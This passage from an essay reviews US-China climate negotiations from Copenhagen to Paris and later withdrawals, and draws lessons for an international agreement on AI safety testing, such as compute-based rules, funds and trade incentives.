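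The missing invitation is believable. The conference was chaotic, and Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009) reported that China's lead negotiator could not even get into the building for three days. But it only explains Thursday night. By Friday morning Wen knew about the leaders' talks and was in the conference centre, and he still sent someone else. (There is some doubt about whom. Qin, in *Time for a plan*, a Chinese reporter's account, has a more junior official, Yu Qingtai, taking over after midday, though the recordings put He Yafei in the room that afternoon.)

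Wen's absence was probably also convenient, because as premier he would have had to answer Obama and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, face to face, whereas a vice minister could refuse repeatedly and then ask for a break.

China had reasons for refusing that had nothing to do with rank. One of its delegates, Lü Xuedu, pointed out that halving 1990 emissions would leave 10.5 billion tonnes a year for the whole world. China alone had emitted 6 billion in 2005 and was growing fast. China even opposed listing the rich countries' own target, an 80% cut, which baffled Merkel. It probably objected because anyone who knew the global limit and the rich countries' share could work out what was left for everyone else.

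Obama finally went looking for Wen on Friday evening and walked in on his meeting with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Within about an hour, Wen accepted two American requests. Each country's own reports would be subject to international "consultations and analysis", and national targets would be listed in an international document. Some of Wen's delegation openly objected. Brookings reports that one member shouted at Obama and that Wen told the interpreter not to translate it.

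A vice minister could hardly have overruled his colleagues like that. Stern, who was in the room, later told an audience at Chatham House that sending a lower-level delegate had "made it very hard to make progress". But He Yafei had already seemed to give way on outside scrutiny before Obama arrived, according to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*. A more senior delegate helped to finish a compromise that was already close, but rank made no visible difference to the 2050 targets. They were the point China cared about most, and they stayed out of the text even with Wen present.

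The United States was not pushing hard for binding targets either. Dialogue Earth's *Recording reveals dramatic Copenhagen closing* reports that Obama's side used China and India's refusal of such targets as a chance to move towards the non-binding approach it preferred.

He Yafei lost his post within weeks. Mail & Guardian's *Fall guy dumped* (2010) relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's suggestion that he was being punished for failing to smooth relations with the West. If so, Chinese delegates at later summits had good reason to consult Beijing even more often. The first of the five questions about meaningful participation is what a delegate can promise. The host of an AI summit should therefore also ask whom the delegate can reach during the meeting and how quickly. The host should also confirm that the invitation has arrived.

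### The deal before the deal

Stern thought China came home from Copenhagen unhappy about its quarrel with poorer countries and its public fight with the United States. He noticed a change in the Chinese approach as early as 2010. He and his counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, met often over the next few years and visited each other's home towns.

In early 2014 someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their national climate targets together, a year before the Paris climate conference. Stern doubted that China would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States while trying to lead the developing countries. Xie was open to the idea. The two sides negotiated for nine months without a leak. Each had to be comfortable with the other's target before its president would join the announcement.

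Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing on November 12, 2014. According to the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get around 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. They also added "in light of different national circumstances" to the old phrase about differentiated responsibilities. The addition allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer, and almost the same words appear in the Paris Agreement.

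Under the Paris Agreement, every country sets its own target, renews it every five years and reports on progress, but has no legal duty to meet it. Because of that design, the agreement did not need the US Senate's approval. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) describes how Stern's team had worked towards it because American politics required rules "applicable to all". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) records that the American and Chinese presidents formally joined the agreement together in Hangzhou in September 2016. The agreement took effect two months later.

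The 2014 announcement deserves credit for much of this, although the American officials who say so were praising their own work. It showed other developing countries that China would accept a target, and it gave Obama an answer to the senators' old complaint. But a government that chooses its own target can choose one it expects to meet anyway. Stern said in 2024 that Chinese emissions were peaking "about now", around five years earlier than promised, which could mean either that China tried harder than it had said it would or that the target was easy to meet.

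### When the Americans leave, and when China hangs up

The United States has abandoned climate agreements three times, and China has stayed each time. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, and China ratified it in 2002. China gave up nothing by ratifying, since Kyoto set no limits on its emissions and let rich countries pay for emission cuts in Chinese factories and count them as their own. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Xi promised to stay, and in September 2020, weeks before the American exit took effect, he set a goal of carbon neutrality before 2060. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026.

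Some technical work survived the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Stern recalled that the American and the Chinese official who had been leading negotiations on detailed reporting rules before Trump took office both stayed on and finished the work.

China's taking part in climate talks has not guaranteed ambitious targets, though. In September 2025, while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement again, Xi promised to cut China's emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. Stern had said a year earlier that the world needed a cut of about 30% from China and that 5 or 10% would be "very bad". China might have chosen the same target under any American president. But in 2025 the US government wasn't pressing for a deeper cut, whereas in 2014 the announcement could not go ahead until the Americans were satisfied with China's target.

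Direct climate talks between China and the United States were easier to disrupt than multilateral ones. China suspended them, along with several military talks, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It still attended the UN climate conference in Egypt during the break. Biden and Xi agreed that November to restart the direct talks, but the climate envoys did not hold full talks in Beijing until July 2023. A working group that the two governments had promised in 2021 started work only after a further agreement in November 2023. This is an argument for doing some technical work on AI in a multilateral body, where a dispute over Taiwan is less likely to end it.

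### The same tools for AI

An AI version of the ozone fund would help poorer countries test and run AI systems if they adopted safety rules. WAICO promises its members access to technology but attaches no such condition. The fund would do little to attract China, which is more likely to be a donor than a recipient. It would also have less to offer than the ozone fund, which paid for substitutes that did the same job as CFCs. If a model is dangerous because it is very good at finding flaws in software, a safer one may be less useful because it is worse at finding them.

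American export controls resemble the ozone trade limits, except that a country could escape those limits by joining the treaty, while no safety promise exempts a Chinese company from the chip rules. In the ten-state example, this is like imposing the penalty of 7 on members and outsiders alike, so that nobody gains by joining. To use chips as an incentive, the US government would have to say what China could do to get more of them, and it has good reasons not to.

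Tying market access to an international audit, as the scientists' Beijing statement did, might work better. Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions can lack credibility and legitimacy. They would also be harder to enforce on AI than on refrigerators, which customs officers can stop at the border, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

The lesson of Kyoto is that an agreement should not use lists of countries to assign different duties. China still calls itself a developing country, and an AI agreement that exempted it on those grounds would have about as little chance in the US Senate as Kyoto did. The rules could instead depend on what a developer is doing. Anyone training a model above a certain size, in California or Hangzhou, would have to test it, and a company in Nairobi would come under the rule once it trained a model that large. Negotiators would have to revise the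 threshold often, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

The two governments have not yet made anything like the 2014 climate announcement. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but neither has told the other what it will require of its own companies. In an equivalent for AI, both presidents would announce on the same day which tests their leading laboratories must run before releasing a model. The lists could differ and need not be legally binding. However, officials would need months to prepare them, and the people in charge of the AI dialogue are also managing a trade war, whereas Stern and Xie worked on little except climate.

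AI differs most from the environment in how the harm arises. In Barrett's model each state's effort adds the same amount of protection, so a state can do less and still benefit from the others' work. But with some AI dangers, a single careless laboratory could cause a disaster for everyone. Suppose the ten states get the full benefit of 30 each if all of them act, and nothing otherwise. A state that leaves then loses its 20 instead of gaining 7, so no penalty is needed to keep it in. All ten will act as long as each believes the danger is real and trusts the other nine to act. But one government that doubts the danger or can't control its companies is enough to ruin the arrangement. A fund or a trade limit would help only if it changed that government's behaviour.

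The other difference is that the United States and China both expect a military advantage from better AI, whereas neither expected one from emitting more CFCs. Concern about relative gains therefore hardly entered the ozone talks. Other countries also had decades to detect a violator's emissions and respond before the worst damage to the ozone layer. They would have much less time to respond to a secret AI training run, which air samples could not detect.
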